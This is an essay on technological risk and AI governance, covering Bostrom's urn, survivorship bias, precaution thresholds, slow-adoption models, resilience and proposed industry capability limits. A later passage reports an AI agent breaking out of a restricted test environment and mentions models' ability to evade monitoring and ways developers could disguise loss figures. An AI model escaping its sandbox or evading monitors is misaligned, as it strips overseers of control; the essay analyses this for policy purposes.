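The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls and no black one so far, but they can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

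Bostrom thinks this good record owes a lot to luck. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. Nobody could have known that before physicists worked out the details. If people could have made a bomb at home from ordinary materials, a few angry individuals could have destroyed the world's cities, and no policy of the time would have stopped them.

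If 1% of the balls are black, the chance of drawing none in 100 tries is 37%, so a clean record of that length would be unsurprising. But the chance of drawing at least one in the next 300 tries is 95%.

Critics object that the urn metaphor gives no evidence about how many black balls there are. The story about easy nuclear bombs shows that a black ball is conceivable, but people can also imagine dangerous inventions that the laws of physics don't allow. This is a good reason not to treat the urn as a forecast.

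Unlike balls in an urn, inventions also change each other's effects. A new germ is less dangerous to a society that can design a vaccine in days, so drawing a white ball can turn a black one grey. Bostrom partly allows for this, since he calls a ball black only "by default", meaning in a world with limited policing and no effective global government. But this raises another objection, because his possible remedies include near-universal surveillance. A government with that power could become a permanent tyranny, which would also be a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and doesn't call for building such a system now.

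### Records that nobody survives to read

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the gap in the evidence that exists because nobody survives their own extinction to record it. They argued that this gap can lead people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

Philosophers disagree about how much a civilisation can learn from having survived. Imagine 1,000 civilisations in which technology can't cause extinction, and another 1,000 in which each general-purpose technology has a 10% chance of doing so. After 24 such technologies, all the safe civilisations and about 80 of the dangerous ones survive. On one view, survivors learn nothing from their clean record, because every survivor has one, and they should still put the chance that their civilisation is dangerous at 50%. On the other view, they should put it at about 7%, because only about 80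 of the 1,080 surviving civilisations are dangerous.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the second view. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he would be foolish to think it needs no explanation. The marksmen probably meant to miss. If Leslie is right, survival is some evidence of safety, although the argument over how to count observers remains open.

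The anthropic shadow hides only extinction and events close to it. An accident that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. If a technology that could kill everyone would usually cause smaller disasters first, the absence of those disasters is reassuring, but much less so if the technology could fail all at once.

### How the stakes set the threshold

A clean record can therefore put an upper limit on the risk but can't show that the risk is close to zero. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how bad a failure would be.

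Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 unit if it goes well and does k units of harm if it goes badly. Allowing it is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × k

which means that p must be below 1/(k + 1). If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the technology rule should yield once the chance of harm passes about 1%. The last column of this table uses the rule of three to show how long a clean record would have to be to rule out a chance that high:

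| Harm as a multiple of the benefit | Chance of harm at which the rule should yield | Independent clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | about 30 |
| 100 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Nobody has 300 independent cases that resemble AI. This doesn't show that AI's risk is above 1%, but anyone who accepts stakes of this size and still defends the technology rule needs other evidence that it isn't.

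The threshold also depends on which policy the government is considering. The table compares allowing a technology with banning it forever, but most proposals for AI are much milder. Suppose a safety test reduces the technology's benefit by a tenth and halves the chance of harm. If the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit, the test is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.2%. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.5% should therefore oppose a ban and support the test.

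Governments already reverse the burden of proof for some technologies. As a Lawfare article noted, the US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aeroplane before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and landing sites. Aviation has become extremely safe under this system, and people can still fly.

### The objection that this could block anything

A critic can reply that arguments from high stakes can be used against any technology, because an opponent only has to imagine a bad enough outcome. Suppose someone claims that a new toaster has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world, and that the end of the world would be a quadrillion times as bad as going without the toaster. Then by the formula we should go without the toaster.

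The same argument works against caution. A ban on AI might prevent the discovery that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions, because all of them carry some risk.

These objections are right about harms that are only imagined. If nobody has any evidence that toasters are more likely to destroy the world than to save it, the two possibilities cancel out. A serious claim of harm needs a mechanism that other people can examine, and sometimes they find that the worry is unfounded.

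This happened with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN switched on in 2008. Some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and a few sued. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, so the physicists also considered much denser stars, which would have trapped such a black hole and are still there. This evidence also avoids the survivorship problem, because people would be here to notice if those stars were missing.

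AI has no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, because nothing comparable has already happened in nature. Critics describe ways AI could cause harm, such as a released model helping someone make a contagious disease, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely they are. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because they are based on neither a suitable reference class nor a tested theory.

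They have a point, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the risk is below 1%. When no number is reliable, the result depends mostly on who has to prove their case. A strict version of the technology rule counts an unmeasured risk as zero, while a strict precautionary principle counts it as enough reason to stop. A more sensible policy would be to learn about the risk while avoiding steps that can't be reversed.

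### Slow adoption as a way to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of that policy. It works as follows:

1. A new technology can raise growth in every sector of the economy, but it may also turn out to have disastrous uses. Society starts with a 20% estimate that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
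2. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimate. After 20 quiet years it is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.
3. If the disaster happens, each sector that uses the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The sectors that are stuck suffer damage for good, and the damage grows as the technology improves.
4. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected cost of getting stuck.

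The best path in this model is to adopt the new technology slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that the damage in different sectors ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

One reason for a better technology to spread more slowly is that the damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm to the sectors that can't escape it. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, permanent damage that starts at one unit a year and grows at 2.6% is worth about 71 units today. If it grows at 3.8%, it is worth 500. Growth is then so close to the discount rate that most of the total comes from the distant future, and the loss from waiting a few years looks small by comparison. The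 60-year figure depends heavily on how close the two rates are and isn't a realistic timetable.

Irreversibility matters even more. If every sector could switch back, then in the model it would be best to adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive, even with a 20% chance of disaster, because people could stop using it. The case for slow adoption also depends on the damage being large. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption.

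Two other assumptions in the model favour delay. The first is that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. In the slower-growing case, the model's formula gives an optimal adoption level of zero for about the first 18 years. The second is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology. In his case for permissionless innovation, Thierer assumes nearly the opposite, that people discover problems mainly through use.

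If Thierer is right about learning, waiting teaches people little, and it would be better to try AI first where failures are easy to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this possibility and recommend studying it. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, since people could investigate questions such as whether laboratory tests find the same dangers as wide release.

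The model provides a stronger reason not to let companies set the pace of adoption. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, because the most harmful use can be one of the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on AI use would slow adoption in every sector without correcting which ones adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and letting other sectors use it freely.

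The economist Joshua Gans found that legal liability for harm often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability lets companies use knowledge of their own products that regulators often lack. But it deters a company only up to what it can pay. Liability gives a firm worth $10 billion no more reason to avoid $10 trillion of damage than $10 billion, since either would bankrupt it. For the largest harms, liability would need to be combined with compulsory insurance or rules imposed in advance.

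### Resilience or restriction

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want governments to build it before resorting to what they call extraordinary intervention.

They list three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. A measure doesn't need all three to qualify, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. Pre-release testing ranks fairly low, while requiring a licence for every new model would rank high.

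One of their examples is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and few people now wish Congress had passed the first draft instead.

Resilience works wherever the danger comes from. A laboratory that screens DNA orders will catch an attacker who learned from a textbook as well as one who learned from a chatbot. Restrictions on models depend on a single barrier, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could break it. A country that had relied on it would then have few other defences.

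Requiring demonstrated harm before regulators act is a problem when the harm is irreversible, because the first demonstration could be a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept precaution when the justification is strong enough, and they consider a measure less extraordinary when no milder alternative would work. The remaining disagreement is about dangers such as contagious disease, where the damage could spread before defenders had time to learn.

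The two approaches can also support each other. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and a thousand hospitals can fix their systems at a rate of a hundred hospitals a week. If the model's developer gives the hospitals access ten weeks before everyone else, they can all finish their repairs in time. If the hospitals have no staff to make the repairs, the early access doesn't help. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions delay wider access by only a few months is therefore a good argument for funding the repairs, but not against the restrictions.

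Governments could prepare without first settling how dangerous AI is. *Radical Optionality* argues that regulatory institutions built for slower change struggle to keep up, and that waiting for experts to agree about AI is also risky. A government that hires people who can test models and trace outbreaks will be better off however dangerous AI turns out to be.

### Limits agreed in advance

People with a lot to gain from the next model will find it easy to decide that the evidence of danger isn't strong enough yet. One remedy is to agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough. Developers could continue as usual until they reached the agreed limit, and would then have to show that the next step was safe.

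Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a version of this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

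In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a restricted test environment. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. This is its main argument for shared limits, since careless companies will take the lead if only the careful ones stop.

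The proposal leaves out the parts that would make it binding. As Constantin points out, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text so far, though Altman and Brockman presented the proposal as a starting point.

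They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which their chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number, companies already record it, and it has kept falling as models have improved.

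Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises these drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored lower on Anthropic's measure of general ability (137, against 149 for o3).

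A company could also make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Such a trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might not be. For example, a developer could mix 10% random noise into a model's predictions and remove the noise whenever it liked. The noise would lower the probability the model gives to the right text by about a tenth, which would raise the loss by about 0.1. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, that increase would hide about eight months of progress at OpenAI's rapid 2026 pace, or almost five years at its earlier pace.

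Most benchmarks have the opposite problem, since companies want high scores on them. Either way, Goodhart's law applies once a measure controls what companies may do. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch the worst cheating by reading the training code and retraining the model briefly to bring out any hidden abilities. But it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company can have honest reasons to change how it trains a model or divides up text.

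Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

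A limit on finished models would leave another problem, which Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Companies could obey the limit while still discovering better training methods. If the limit were lifted, or one company broke it, a company could apply years of unused discoveries to a single new model. Something similar may already have happened by accident, if OpenAI's sudden gains in 2026 came from applying two years of accumulated research at once.

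Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that delay is useful in itself and that companies that have accepted one imperfect limit can improve it later. They would prefer a version that also restricts the search for better training methods and has an independent judge. Their argument seems right as long as people treat the first limit as provisional. The limit would do harm if governments and the public took it as proof that the problem was solved.

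Agreed limits can also become outdated, because they depend on preconditions just as rules of thumb do. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than anyone had used up to then. The limit assumed that dangerous abilities require enormous amounts of computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes how newer techniques, such as training one model on another's output, let models gain such abilities with less. The threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Kaplan wrote that December that they had used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of them were among the most capable models in the world.

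Measuring several things at once would help, as would a fixed date for reviewing the limit. Someone also has to do the checking. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They include outside audits, evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It will be hard to get rival companies to accept any of this voluntarily. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to slow down even its own work, let alone everyone's.

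### How US policy has moved

The United States has moved away from allowing AI by default but has not agreed on a threshold. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and his administration promised to remove barriers to AI. In June 2026 the administration issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states explicitly that it creates no licensing requirement.

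On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the arrangement amounts to a licensing system in practice. Companies have good reason to treat a voluntary process as compulsory if the government can take their products off the market for nearly three weeks.

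The forced withdrawal has all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks, since the government acted on anticipated harm, restricted the developer rather than a criminal, and relied on executive power. In May, before this happened, they warned that rumours of licensing pointed in this direction.

People who want more precaution shouldn't be satisfied either, because a burden of proof is useful only if the developer knows what it has to prove and outsiders can judge whether it has proved it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models returned because they had become safer, because the first decision was a mistake, or because of political pressure.
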